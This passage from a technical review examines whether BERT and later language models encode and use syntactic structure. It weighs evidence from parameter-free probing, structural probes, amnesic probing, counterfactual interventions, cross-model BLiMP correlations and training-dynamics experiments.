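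To measure how much "closed" affects "Sunday" in "It closed on Sunday", they first mask "Sunday" and record BERT's final vector at that position. They then mask "closed" as well and record the vector again. The impact of "closed" on "Sunday" is the distance between the two vectors:

f(i, j) = ‖H(sentence without i)ᵢ − H(sentence without i and j)ᵢ‖

Here H(…)ᵢ is BERT's vector at position i. Repeating this for every ordered pair of words gives a table of impacts, and a standard algorithm finds the tree with the greatest total impact.

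On 1,000 English sentences annotated in UD, the trees had a UAS of 41.7. A chain in which each word's head is the next word scored 35.0, and a BERT with random weights scored 10.2. All the methods received the correct root.

UAS counts every disagreement about head words as an error, so Wu and colleagues also used two more tolerant measures. UUAS ignores the direction of the link between two words. Neutral edge direction (NED) counts a word's predicted head word as correct if, in the treebank's tree, the predicted word is that word's head word, its dependent, or the head word of its head word. NED therefore accepts the reversal that separates UD from SUD in a prepositional phrase.

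| Measure | Perturbed Masking | Chain | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAS | 41.7 | 35.0 | 6.7 |
| UUAS | 52.1 | 39.9 | 12.2 |
| NED | 69.6 | 41.2 | 28.4 |

The lead grows as the scoring becomes more tolerant, which suggests that many of the method's errors are disagreements about convention. In "It closed on Sunday", for example, the method made "on" the head of "Sunday". UD does the opposite, but another established scheme also treats "on" as the head. Wu's team also used the extracted trees in a sentiment classifier, where they helped about as much as a parser's trees or more. The team concluded that BERT had acquired "its own syntax" in training, without copying a human design.

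That conclusion is too strong for these results. The tree-building algorithm they preferred forbids crossing edges, which is a good assumption about English but comes from the researchers, not BERT. The UAS fell below the chain's score, to 33.2, with an algorithm that allows crossing edges, and to 34.1 when they measured impact by the change in the masked word's probability instead of the change in its vector. If BERT has a syntax of its own, these choices should not so strongly affect whether it shows up.

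The phrase-structure results are weaker still. Wu's team repeatedly split each sentence where the impact between the two parts was low compared with the impact within them. They scored the phrases by F1, which combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of true phrases found. On the standard *Wall Street Journal* test set, BERT scored 42.1, compared with 39.8 for a right-branching tree, which always splits off the first word.

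Niu, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Using Roark-Hollingshead Distance to Probe BERT's Syntactic Competence*, compared BERT's trees with the right-branching trees directly. The F1 between them was 56.1, so BERT's trees resembled this right-branching baseline more than they resembled the linguists' trees. Random vectors scored 29.7 with the same splitting method, so the method alone can supply about that much of the score. Niu and colleagues also expected neighbouring words to affect each other less when they belong to different large phrases, but found weak correlations in the opposite direction.

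### Words that predict each other

Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues (2021), in *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence*, used a similar procedure to test a narrower hypothesis, that words joined by a grammatical relation are the ones that best predict each other. Their measure is contextualized pointwise mutual information (CPMI):

CPMI(i; j) = log [ p(wordᵢ | all other words) / p(wordᵢ | all other words except j) ]

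Suppose that in "That theory is realistic", BERT gives "realistic" a probability of 0.02 when it can use "theory" and 0.005 when "theory" is masked too. The ratio is 4, and its logarithm in base 2 gives a CPMI of 2 bits. Hoover's team added the values for both directions and found the tree with the highest total.

On *Wall Street Journal* sentences, the trees from BERT-base had a UUAS of 46 and those from BERT-large had 47. A baseline that links each word to the next scored 49, and random trees scored 22. The trees from multilingual BERT scored slightly higher than this baseline in some languages, such as German (46 against 42), and lower in others, such as Korean (49 against 58).

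BERT's scores came mainly from edges between neighbouring words. These make up 49% of the edges in the treebank, but 72% of those in the trees from BERT-base. BERT-large found only 13% of the true edges between non-neighbouring words, barely more than the 10% that random trees found. The method beat both baselines on only a few relations, including direct objects.

To test whether the meanings of particular words obscure the grammar, Hoover and colleagues measured how well parts of speech predict each other, but the resulting trees were no better. Using a model trained to reconstruct syntax trees did not help either.

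These results do not show that BERT lacks syntax. In the paper's example, "Several ravens flew out of their nests", "ravens" and "nests" help predict each other although no dependency joins them. A model that represented grammar perfectly should still use that association. The structural probe's much higher scores are compatible with these results, because its matrix can discard most of what the vectors contain, while CPMI measures everything that helps predict a word.

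But the results count against the idea that strong mutual influence reveals a grammar particular to each model. The trees from different models shared only 25% to 48% of their edges, although the models were trained on similar tasks. If each tree showed its model's own grammar, these models would have learned very different grammars of English.

*What Does Parameter-free Probing Really Uncover?* (Buder-Gröndahl, 2024) compared Perturbed Masking's trees for BERT with UD and found several major discrepancies that have no counterpart in linguistic theory. The disagreements are therefore not all like the "on Sunday" case, where BERT's tree follows a different but respectable scheme. Buder-Gröndahl questions whether human grammar is the right analogy for interpreting BERT.

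### Structure that dependency distances leave out

Trained probes can also show differences that their training trees don't encode. Kennedy's *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models* introduced a test that trains a structural probe on dependency trees and applies it to sentences with the same dependency tree but different structures in generative syntax, the tradition that Chomsky founded. "She seems to sleep" and "She tries to sleep" are such a pair. In many generative analyses, "she" starts out as the subject of "sleep" in the first sentence, while "sleep" has its own silent subject in the second.

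Chen and Chin extended Kennedy's work from a few small models, including BERT, to their 13 larger ones. The probe distance between the second pronoun and the last verb was larger in the question with "expect him to eat" than in "What did she see him eat?", and smaller in the one with "think he ate".

They explain this with phases, the units in which Chomsky's later theory builds sentences. Once a phase is complete, later steps can reach only its edge, so "what" has to move to the front of the question in stages. By Chen and Chin's count, it crosses one phase boundary in the question with "see", two with "expect" and three with "think". They expected the distance between "what" and the second pronoun to grow with the number of boundaries, even though these words are always two links apart in the dependency tree. In all 13 models, the distance was larger with "think" than with "see". The smaller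 increase for "expect" was clear in only ten.

Phase theory describes how sentences are built and does not cover distances between vectors, so using it to explain the distance between the pronoun and the verb requires an extra assumption. Chen and Chin assume that a boundary between two words pushes them apart, while a phase that contains both draws them together. Only the boundary applies in "him to eat", but both apply in "he ate", where the shared phase must have the stronger effect to explain the shorter distance. Because the two effects oppose each other and their sizes are unknown, the account could also have explained a longer distance.

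A further test used "expect" in both kinds of question, adding "What did she expect he ate?" The distance between pronoun and verb was still larger in the infinitival version in every model, by 0.19 to 0.39. The meaning of the main verb therefore cannot have caused that difference, but the intervening "to" could have. The "to" cannot explain why the distance is shorter in "he ate" than in "him eat", but in this test four of the 13 models showed a slight increase there instead.

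Swapping the internal states of "think" and "expect" (activation patching) is better evidence because it leaves the words unchanged. Inserting the state from "think" at "expect" in an early layer may make the model treat the clause more like one that follows "think". If it does, the distance between "what" and "him" should grow, and the distance between "him" and "eat" should shrink.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the distance between "what" and "him" rose by 0.22 and the distance between "him" and "eat" fell by 0.37. The reverse swap lowered the first distance by 0.41 and raised the second by 0.49. Swapping in another verb of the same kind changed the distances by at most 0.07. The five models that did not fully follow the predictions include both the smallest and the largest Gemma model, so size does not explain the failures. Chen and Chin have no other explanation for them.

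The patch shows that in most of these models, information about the main verb affects how the words after it are arranged, in ways that neither "to" nor the form of the pronoun can explain. It is much weaker evidence for phases, because any grammar has to record that "think" takes a clause with a tensed verb and "expect" can take an infinitive. UD records much of this difference in its relation labels, which the structural probe ignores. The models therefore encode more than UD distances, though not necessarily more than UD as a whole.

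The claim that the dependency distance stays fixed also depends on the annotation. Some schemes treat "him" as the object of "see" or "expect" rather than the subject of "eat". The path from "him" to "eat" then runs through the main verb and has two edges, while "he" and "ate" are still one edge apart. Probes that had learned this pattern would give "he ate" a shorter distance even if phases played no role. Chen and Chin verified the distances with an automatic parser that makes the pronoun the subject of "eat", and note that the other analysis would increase the distance in infinitives. But that analysis can't explain all their results, because it would also put "what" closer to "he" in the question with "think" than to "him" in the others, and the results were the reverse.

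### What "BERT represents trees" could mean

Kulmizev and Nivre ask whether a high score on a treebank shows that its trees are *the* structures a model encodes, or whether other plausible trees could be recovered about as accurately. Their question reflects an ambiguity in the claim that BERT represents trees. The claim may mean that BERT has a tree-like structure that its computations use. It may also mean only that a linguist's tree describes a pattern in BERT's vectors well, as Fibonacci numbers describe the spirals of a sunflower without being stored in the plant.

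In the abstract of the talk *Linguistic representations in large language models*, Buder-Gröndahl argues that the claim is trivially true on some readings and trivially false on others, and that a useful meaning in between is surprisingly hard to find. For example, if representing a tree only requires that someone could compute the tree from the vectors, then a list of the sentence's words also represents the tree. If representing a tree requires nodes and labeled edges stored in the network, BERT has none, since its vectors contain only numbers.

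The best reply treats representation as structural correspondence. A map represents a town because distances on paper match distances between streets, even though the map contains no streets. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, examines what such an account would require of language models, though his subject is whether they can represent the world outside language. Applied to syntax, the account makes a reasonable middle reading of Hewitt and Manning's hypothesis that distances between vectors, after a single linear transformation, match distances in the tree. This hypothesis is testable, and it largely failed for the baselines.

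The reply also makes the choice of scheme less troubling, since two schemes can follow different conventions and both be accurate. UD and SUD trees differ mainly in how they treat function words, so a model could encode the relations they share and enough about function words for a probe to recover either tree. This argument is weaker for phrase structure or phases because, as Kulmizev and Nivre point out, converting between theories usually loses information.

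Correspondence alone is a weak condition, since many things share a structure by accident. Philosophers who favour such accounts therefore usually require that the system also use the correspondence, as a traveller uses a map to choose a turning. The arrangement of BERT's vectors would thus have to help it predict words. If later layers did not use that arrangement, the probe could still recover the same trees, but they would be a linguist's description of BERT rather than something BERT represents.

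## Encoded or used? Interventions and behaviour

A network can hold information that makes no difference to its output. Suppose one of the 768 numbers in each of BERT's vectors gave the word's depth in the syntax tree, but every later layer multiplied that number by zero. A probe would read the depths perfectly, yet BERT would predict the same words if the number were random. A high probing score therefore does not show that BERT uses syntax trees to predict words.

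To test whether a model uses the syntax it encodes, some researchers change the syntactic information inside the model and check whether its predictions change. Others compare many models to see whether those whose syntax trees are easier to recover also perform better on grammaticality tests.

### Properties that a task cannot use

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that networks encode properties that are useless for their task. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They selected 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense from a standard collection of 392,702 training pairs. Because tense never varies in this selection, it cannot help a network trained on these pairs. They made two similar selections, one with only singular subjects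 and one with only singular objects.

After training, they froze each network and trained a probe to recover the property from the network's vectors for other sentences. For comparison, they probed a copy of the network trained on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the table shows the probe's accuracy for a recurrent network that averages its internal states over the sentence.

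| Property | Trained on ordinary pairs | Trained on pairs where the property never varies |
|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Most of this information came from the GloVe vectors that the networks started with. When the starting vectors were random, the probe's accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, again whether or not tense had varied in training. In another experiment, the task was to compare the first letters of two strings. The researchers inserted a "c" further along in a random half of the strings, and the probe still identified the strings containing a "c" far more often than chance.

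These networks are much simpler than BERT, and distinguishing past from present did not help with their task. Representing syntax does help with BERT's task, as the chef sentence illustrates, so the experiment does not make it likely that BERT ignores syntax. BERT's starting vectors also contain no trees for it to pass on. But BERT could compute syntactic structure as a by-product of something else, and a probing score would not distinguish this from structure that BERT uses.

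### Removing a property

If BERT uses a property to predict words, its predictions should get worse without it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT-base with the following procedure:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property, such as part of speech, from BERT's vectors.
2. Remove from every vector the directions that the classifier relies on.
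3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until it does at most one point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Let BERT predict words from the reduced vectors.

For a single direction u of length 1, the removal replaces a vector h with h − (u·h)u. If u is (1, 0), the vector (3, 2) becomes (0, 2), and no classifier can use the first coordinate. If a property has many labels, each round can remove one direction per label. Since any removal may do harm, the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

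The table gives their results for masked words, using vectors from BERT's last layer. The last three columns show how often BERT predicted the right word.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Original vectors | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 84.4% | 240 | 57.0% | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| Relation to the head word | 71.2% | 820 | 57.0% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
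| Start of a phrase | 85.5% | 35 | 57.7% | 56.9% | 57.5% |
| End of a phrase | 83.2% | 52 | 57.7% | 56.2% | 57.3% |

The result for part of speech is good evidence of use, because removing random directions did little harm. BERT's accuracy fell most on function words. For determiners it dropped from 82% to 17%, but for nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, BERT now predicted "rotate" instead of "and", or "final" instead of "a".

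The result for grammatical relations is uninformative. The 820 directions come from 20 rounds with 41 labels each, but a vector has only 768 numbers, so the procedure erased the whole vector. Without masking, it removed 738 directions, and BERT's accuracy dropped from 94.1% to 7.1%. Elazar and colleagues concluded that dependency information is important for predicting words. But removing 738 random directions reduced accuracy to 12.3%, so only about five points of the drop can be attributed to the relations themselves.

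The gap between encoding and use is clearest for phrase boundaries. The probe found the starts of phrases with 85.5% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always giving the more common answer, yet removing this information from the last layer hardly affected BERT's predictions. However, BERT has almost finished computing its predictions by that layer. Removing phrase boundaries did the most damage in layers 5 to 7, close to where the structural probe recovers trees best, although the effect of removing phrase starts was small there too. BERT may therefore use phrase structure in the middle layers but not at the end.

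Removing a property can also remove other information, because a classifier will rely on anything that correlates with the property. A word's position, for example, is related to its grammatical function. To check for such damage, the researchers gave BERT the correct labels and retrained the word prediction step. For part of speech, accuracy rose to 66.5%, above the original 57.0%. They took such recoveries as a sign that the removal had been selective. But the labels also told BERT the masked word's part of speech, which it did not have before, and this useful new information could have made up for other damage.

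The opposite error is also possible, because the procedure removes only what a linear classifier can find, and later layers sometimes made the property easier to detect again. Even if BERT uses the property, the effect may be small because the model recovered the information.

### Changing the parse

Changing a tree allows a more precise test than removing one, because the new tree implies a specific change in the output. *What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021) used sentences with two possible structures, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling." The missing word is "was" if only the dog is falling, and "were" if the woman saw that both were falling.

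The researchers first trained probes on the layers of BERT-large to predict syntactic distances. They ran an ambiguous sentence through BERT up to a chosen layer and then adjusted its vectors until the probe's distances matched one of the two trees. In its simplest form, each adjustment is

z ← z − η ∇L(p(z), s)

Here z stands for the sentence's vectors, p(z) for the distances the probe predicts from them, and s for the distances in the chosen tree. L measures the error, ∇L is the direction of change in z that increases the error fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The probe stays fixed. BERT's remaining layers then process the adjusted vectors and predict the missing word.

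On 243 sentences of this kind, adjusting the vectors towards the plural tree in layers 6 to 14 made plural verbs such as "were" more likely, as expected. At every layer from 4 to 21, plural verbs were more likely after an adjustment towards the plural tree than after one towards the singular tree. The same method worked on "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", where the blank could be an adverb such as "immediately" or a subject such as "she". Adjusting the vectors towards the tree for the adverb reading made adverbs more likely.

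This is much better evidence of use than a probing score, because changing what the probe reads also changed BERT's predictions in the right direction. The evidence applies less well to Hewitt and Manning's structural probe. Their linear distance probe had weaker effects than the most effective probe, a non-linear network with three layers, and their depth probe produced no consistent change.

Another explanation does not require BERT to use the tree. Diego-Simón and colleagues' tests suggested that probes draw on whether nouns and verbs are singular or plural. If so, adjusting the vectors towards the plural tree might directly mark the blank as plural, and BERT would not have to derive the number from the structure. Adjusting only the vectors of the other words could rule this out.

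The method failed on a version of BERT fine-tuned to answer questions. The model had to identify who was desperate in the sentence "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge". The probes recovered syntax from this model well, but changing the tree had no consistent effect on whether its answer included the women. Tucker and colleagues suggested that the model might not use the syntactic information their probes detected.

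### When the same information is stored twice

A year later, a group that included all three researchers proposed a different explanation for this failure in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022). They pointed out that a model may store the same syntactic information more than once. Suppose a vector contains a word's depth twice, as (2, 2), and the probe reads only the second number while the model's later layers use only the first. Using the probe to change the depth to 3 then gives (2, 3). This changes the probe's tree but not the model's output, even though the model does use depth.

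To look for such redundancy, they estimated how much information the vectors in layer 4 of BERT-base contain about each word's depth. The first 384 numbers of a vector contained about 2.2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the other 384 contained 2.6, and the whole vector contained 2.7. If the two halves had contained entirely separate information, the whole vector would have contained at least 4.8 nats, so most of the information about depth in one half is also in the other.

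Their remedy was to train the probe with dropout, which blanks out random parts of its input. The probe can then no longer rely on one copy of the syntactic information, so it learns to use every copy, and adjusting the vectors changes them all. Depth probes trained with 40% of their input blanked out produced clear effects on BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs.

Dropout also changed the results for question answering. For "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?", the model's answers now depended on the tree the researchers imposed. The effects were smaller for relative clauses and prepositional phrases. In a further test, the researchers imposed the correct tree on sentences such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green" and asked what was green. The model answered more accurately than with its original vectors.

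Dropout lowered the probes' scores on the usual parsing measures. The probes that recovered trees less accurately were therefore better at changing the model's behaviour, which is a good reason not to choose a probe by its UUAS alone. But a probe that uses more of the vector also changes more of it. When the researchers used the highest dropout rates and pushed the vectors hardest towards the correct tree, question answering improved less. They suspected that these vectors no longer resembled those the model normally produces.

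Two BERT models trained for natural language inference did not respond to any of the probes. Tucker and colleagues inferred that these models may not use syntax. Supplying the correct tree was a weak test for one of them, because that model already answered 99% of the questions correctly and could hardly improve.

### Comparing trees with grammar across 32 models

Interventions examine one model at a time. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025), which Manning co-authored, compared 32 models to test whether those with more recoverable trees are better at grammar. The models had 14 million to 8 billion parameters. Seven were of BERT's general type, including RoBERTa but not BERT itself.

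The measure of grammar was BLiMP, a collection of minimal pairs. A minimal pair consists of two sentences that differ in one point, of which one is grammatical and the other is not:

- The prints of every vase aggravate Nina.
- The prints of every vase aggravates Nina.

A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, which cover 13 grammatical phenomena.

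The researchers trained three syntactic probes on each model. The first was Hewitt and Manning's structural probe. The second, the orthogonal probe, rotates the vectors and then stretches or shrinks each axis. The third picks each word's head, which produces directed trees, so its accuracy is measured by UAS. An automatic parser supplied the trees for training and scoring. The researchers chose the best layer for each probe on the Penn Treebank, then applied the probe to BLiMP's grammatical sentences.

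A model with better vectors in general might do well on both tests for reasons unrelated to syntax. The team therefore added a control probe, which predicts how far apart the GloVe vectors of two words with the same part of speech are. This task is mainly about word meaning. They then fitted a straight line to the results of the 32 models:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score + error

| Probe | Slope β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
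|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |

A slope of 0.133 means that a 10-point increase in UUAS was associated with a 1.3-point increase in BLiMP accuracy. The p-value is the probability of a slope at least this far from zero if the two scores were unrelated, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. Adjusted R² is roughly the share of the variation in BLiMP accuracy that the probe's score accounts for. The structural probe's score accounted for about 5%, hardly more than the control probe's.

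The team also analysed each of the 13 phenomena separately, correcting for multiple tests. Only anaphor agreement, as in "The girls admired themselves" rather than "herself", gave a significant result. The structural probe had a p-value of 0.019 and an adjusted R² of 0.268 there, and the orthogonal probe did somewhat better. The head word probe gave no significant result. For subject-verb agreement, which seems to depend directly on the syntax tree, the slopes of all three syntactic probes were slightly negative.

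Even the one positive result is doubtful, because the control probe, which tests for word meaning, significantly predicted how well models handle irregular verb forms (p = 0.009). The two should be largely unrelated. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that an isolated correlation like this is not evidence that syntactic representations explain a model's behaviour.

### Checking the edge that matters

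Average UUAS gives little weight to the edges that decide difficult cases, so the team also examined single edges. In the example about Nina, the critical edge joins "prints" to "aggravate". A model that represents this edge has the information it needs to choose the plural verb. The researchers took four difficult sets of sentence pairs, two on agreement and two on questions such as "what did she see". For each pair, they compared two outcomes: whether the structural probe found the critical edge in the grammatical sentence, and whether the model preferred that sentence.

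In three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched in only about 40% to 60% of pairs for most models. A match means that the probe found the edge and the model chose the right sentence, or that both failed. The match rate depends heavily on how difficult each test is, so a rate near 50% does not by itself show that the two outcomes are unrelated. For example, if the probe finds the edge in 90% of sentences and the model judges half of the pairs correctly, the match rate must lie between 40% and 60%, however closely the two are related. Detecting a relationship would require comparing the match rate with the rate expected by chance from the two separate scores.

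Another test compared the UUAS of sentences from pairs that a model judged correctly with the UUAS of sentences from pairs it got wrong. At least five models had significantly better trees for the correct pairs in only 8 of the 67 sets. However, when a model makes few mistakes, the test has few sentences to compare and can easily miss a difference.

### Why the weak correlation settles little

The comparison across models casts serious doubt on using UUAS to rank models by their grammar, but it is much weaker evidence that syntactic representations have no effect on behaviour.

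The sample is small, with only 32 models, and several belong to the same family, such as the four sizes of GPT-2, so there are fewer than 32 independent cases. The published figures imply a correlation of about 0.28 between UUAS and BLiMP accuracy, below the roughly 0.35 needed for significance with 32 models. The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from about −0.03 to 0.30, so the data are compatible with no relationship, but also with one in which BLiMP accuracy rises three points for every ten points of UUAS.

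Most of the models also do well on BLiMP, which leaves little variation for a probe to predict. The paper mentions this when explaining the head word probe's result. Differences in architecture may also hide a relationship. Models that read in both directions can have a higher UUAS than much larger left-to-right models, for reasons that need not make them better at grammar.

Above all, a correlation across models does not test what causes behaviour within a model. Engine power may not predict how long people take to drive to work, because almost every engine is powerful enough, but no car would move without an engine. Similarly, all 32 models might rely on their syntactic representations but encode more syntax than most of BLiMP requires. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they made no causal interventions, but add that their negative results leave no correlation to investigate further.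 That does not follow, because an intervention could reveal an effect even if the correlation across models were exactly zero.

Their recommendation to test agreement directly is still sound, because UUAS is not a reliable substitute for finding out how well a model handles it. This also weakens the PNAS paper's statement that the models "know about" syntactic relations, insofar as it rests on probing scores alone.

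### Telling and promising

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, compared encoding and behaviour on the same sentences. Mary is the one to leave in "John told Mary to leave" (object control), but John is the one to leave in "John promised Mary to leave" (subject control). A model that picks the noun nearest to "leave" will get the first sentence right and the second wrong.

The researchers wrote 48 such sentences in English, Chinese and German and tested seven models in three ways. They asked each model who was to leave, using two question formats. They applied the model's output step, which normally turns the final layer's vectors into word probabilities, to the vectors of earlier layers. Finally, they trained linear probes on the internal states. The table shows four of the models. "Instruct" marks versions trained further to follow instructions.

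| Model | Model's answers | Output step at the best layer | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B Base | 59.4% | 70.8% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | 51.0% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 79.2% | 79.2% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B Base | 57.3% | 68.8% | 81.2% |

The largest gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy was for subject control in Qwen3-0.6B Instruct. With one question format, the model answered 25% of the subject-control questions correctly, while the best probe scored 90.3%. Lu and colleagues concluded that the models encode who is to leave but default to the nearest noun when they answer.

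Their own additional tests weaken this conclusion. The probe's score is the best over all layers and several combinations of words, while the score for the answers is an average of two formats. With only 48 sentences, choosing the best of so many probes will produce some high scores by luck. The probe's task is also easier than it sounds, because the two people appear in the same order in both kinds of sentence and the probe only has to recognise whether the verb is of the "tell" or the "promise" type.

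To test whether the probes had memorised verbs, the researchers tried them on verbs absent from the probes' training data. In the six smaller models, accuracy on subject control fell by at least 30 points. In the 14-billion-parameter model, it hardly changed, going from 95.8% to 94.4% for one combination of words. Only this model seems to represent the distinction in a general way.

But in this model, most of the gap between probe results and behaviour depends on how the question is asked. When the researchers presented the answer options in both orders and averaged the results, the model scored 92% or 94%, depending on the format, and slightly higher on subject control alone. A different scoring method with a single order still gave 50% on subject control. The evidence for general encoding therefore comes from a model that usually answers correctly once the order of the options is balanced.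 The smaller models have large gaps, but their probes depend on particular verbs.

The interventions in the same study are more informative about whether the model uses the information that the probe found. In Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, the researchers shifted the vectors towards the correct answer along the probe's direction. Even large shifts corrected none of the model's 18 wrong answers on subject control. The researchers then replaced the vectors of the two names and the final verb with those from another sentence of the same type. At layer 26, this corrected wrong answers 37 percentage points more often when the model had answered the other sentence correctly than when it had not. The probe had worked best at an earlier layer, layer 16.

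So these vectors do influence the answer, but not through the direction the probe uses. The redundancy that Tucker's group found in BERT could be one reason, since a push along one direction leaves other copies of the information unchanged. Replacing a whole vector also transfers everything else in it, so the experiment shows that the vectors affect the answer but not which information in them is responsible.

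### Supplying trees from outside

Probing scores and grammar scores can rise together within a model. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* describes an experiment that gave two existing models syntax trees from an automatic parser. An additional attention step lets each word's vector draw on vectors for the phrases in the tree, and a learned gate controls how much. Training adjusts only added components, not the original weights.

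| BLiMP accuracy | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| Further training without trees | 80.9% | 80.7% |
| Further training with trees | 83.1% | 84.6% |

Further training helped by itself, so the trees account for about two points of the improvement in Qwen and four in Llama. The trees' structure had to be correct, since Qwen's accuracy fell below the original model's with random trees (74.4%) and permuted trees (60.6%). However, on CoLA, a grammar test that involves judging whether single sentences are acceptable, Llama improved but Qwen did worse than before.

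The added trees also raised UUAS, mainly in the lower and upper layers. This need not contradict the weak correlation across 32 models, because the same trees could affect the two scores separately. They might help the model predict words and also leave traces in its vectors that the probe can read but the model does not use. The parser also analyses the whole sentence in advance, so although the model cannot see phrases that extend beyond the current word, the parser's analysis of earlier phrases may depend on later words. The experiment shows that these models can use a good tree when they get one, but not that they were already using the trees that a probe finds in their own vectors.

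## Was the structure learned from raw text?

Manning and colleagues called the structure they found in BERT "emergent". This can mean that the structure was absent before training, that nobody supplied syntax trees, or that the network's architecture did not build it in. The 2020 evidence supports the first two claims, because untrained networks do much worse on the same tests and BERT's pretraining included no trees. It provides little evidence about the third, because testing an untrained network shows what random weights encode, not what kind of structure the architecture makes the network likely to learn. Similarly, a newborn's failure on a test of English grammar would not be evidence against an innate bias.

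Spaces and punctuation already divide raw text into words and sentences, whereas children have to find these units in a stream of sound. *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* suggests that a network can learn syntax without these divisions. It applied structural probes to Wav2Vec 2.0, a network that learns by reconstructing masked stretches of speech. A version trained on spoken English reached a distance correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.81 for a text model with 1.4 billion parameters. Versions trained on French or music also scored fairly high, but their distances matched a simple chain of words about as well as the syntax tree, and only the English versions matched the tree better. The researchers still had to give the probe the start and end of each word.

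### When syntax appears in training

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT-base three times, starting from different random weights, and tested it throughout training. Following Clark's method, they derived a parse from the attention weights and scored it by the share of words assigned the correct head. They measured the model's grammatical knowledge with BLiMP's minimal pairs.

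They located the start of a sudden improvement in a score f at the training step t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

where Δ is a fixed number of steps. If the score is 10, 12 and 30 at three successive checkpoints, the value at the middle one is 18 − 2 = 16.

In all three runs, the attention parse improved abruptly during a steep fall in BERT's prediction error, between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The parse then levelled off while the error kept falling, and BLiMP accuracy jumped only after that. Each step processed 256 sequences of up to 512 tokens, so the steep fall began after roughly 2.6 billion tokens.

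To test whether the grammar depends on the attention, Chen's team added a term to the training loss:

L = L_prediction + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ γ(i, j)

The sums run over each word i and its dependents j, and γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive λ penalises attention along the edges of the syntax tree, and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps.

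| Attention along tree edges | Prediction loss (lower is better) | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

With the penalty in place throughout, neither jump clearly occurred. The penalised model still got 67% of the pairs right, where guessing would give 50%, so Chen and colleagues went too far in concluding that this kind of attention is necessary for grammatical ability. Rewarding the attention did not improve grammar, and across ordinary runs that started from different random weights, the accuracy of the attention parse did not correlate with the model's abilities. The penalty may also have done other damage. Words joined by an edge are often neighbours, so penalising attention between them makes it harder to use nearby words in general.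 Penalising attention between equally close words not joined by an edge would help to separate the two effects.

The experiment is still better evidence than a test of a finished model, since it changed what BERT could learn. It also revealed a competing strategy, because the prediction error dropped suddenly at about 6,000 steps even with the penalty. When the penalty was lifted well before then, syntactic attention developed slightly earlier than usual. Lifting it during the drop produced the worst models, and when the penalty stayed on longer, the jump in syntactic attention never happened.

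### From phrases to clauses

A finished BERT also goes through stages each time it processes a sentence, from one layer to the next. *Derivational Probing* (2025) used the structural probe to find out which parts of the tree become recoverable first. It summarises each part by its expected layer:

E = Σ ℓ · [S(ℓ) − S(ℓ − 1)] / Σ [S(ℓ) − S(ℓ − 1)]

S(ℓ) is the UUAS for that part of the tree when the probe can use all layers up to ℓ. If the score rises from 40 at the input to 60, 70 and 80 at layers 1, 2 and 3, the expected layer is (20 × 1 + 10 × 2 + 10 × 3) / 40 = 1.75.

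The study used 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, such as "The film received positive reviews from critics." In both sizes of BERT, edges inside phrases, like the one from "positive" to "reviews", had a lower expected layer than the edges joining the main verb to its dependents. The paper calls this a bottom-up derivation. But edges inside short phrases tend to span fewer words, so BERT may instead connect nearby words before distant ones. Comparing edges of equal length would distinguish these explanations.

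In GPT-2, which has a similar stack of layers but reads left to right, both kinds of edge appeared at about the same depth. Stacking layers therefore does not automatically produce the bottom-up order.

*Derivational Probing* also links the timing to errors in subject-verb agreement. The main verb's edges tended to appear too early in sentences that BERT-base got wrong and too late in those that BERT-large got wrong. *Derivational Probing* infers that there is a best time to connect the main verb. The evidence is thin, because the models made only 16 and 17 errors in 1,000 pairs and the two patterns are opposite.

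### A test for structural bias

To find out what a network is inclined to learn, researchers train it on examples that fit two rules and then test it where the rules disagree. The classic case is the English yes/no question. "The chef can help the guests who have arrived" becomes "Can the chef help the guests who have arrived?" A learner could get this right with either of two rules:

- Linear rule: move the first auxiliary verb to the front.
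- Hierarchical rule: move the auxiliary of the main clause to the front.

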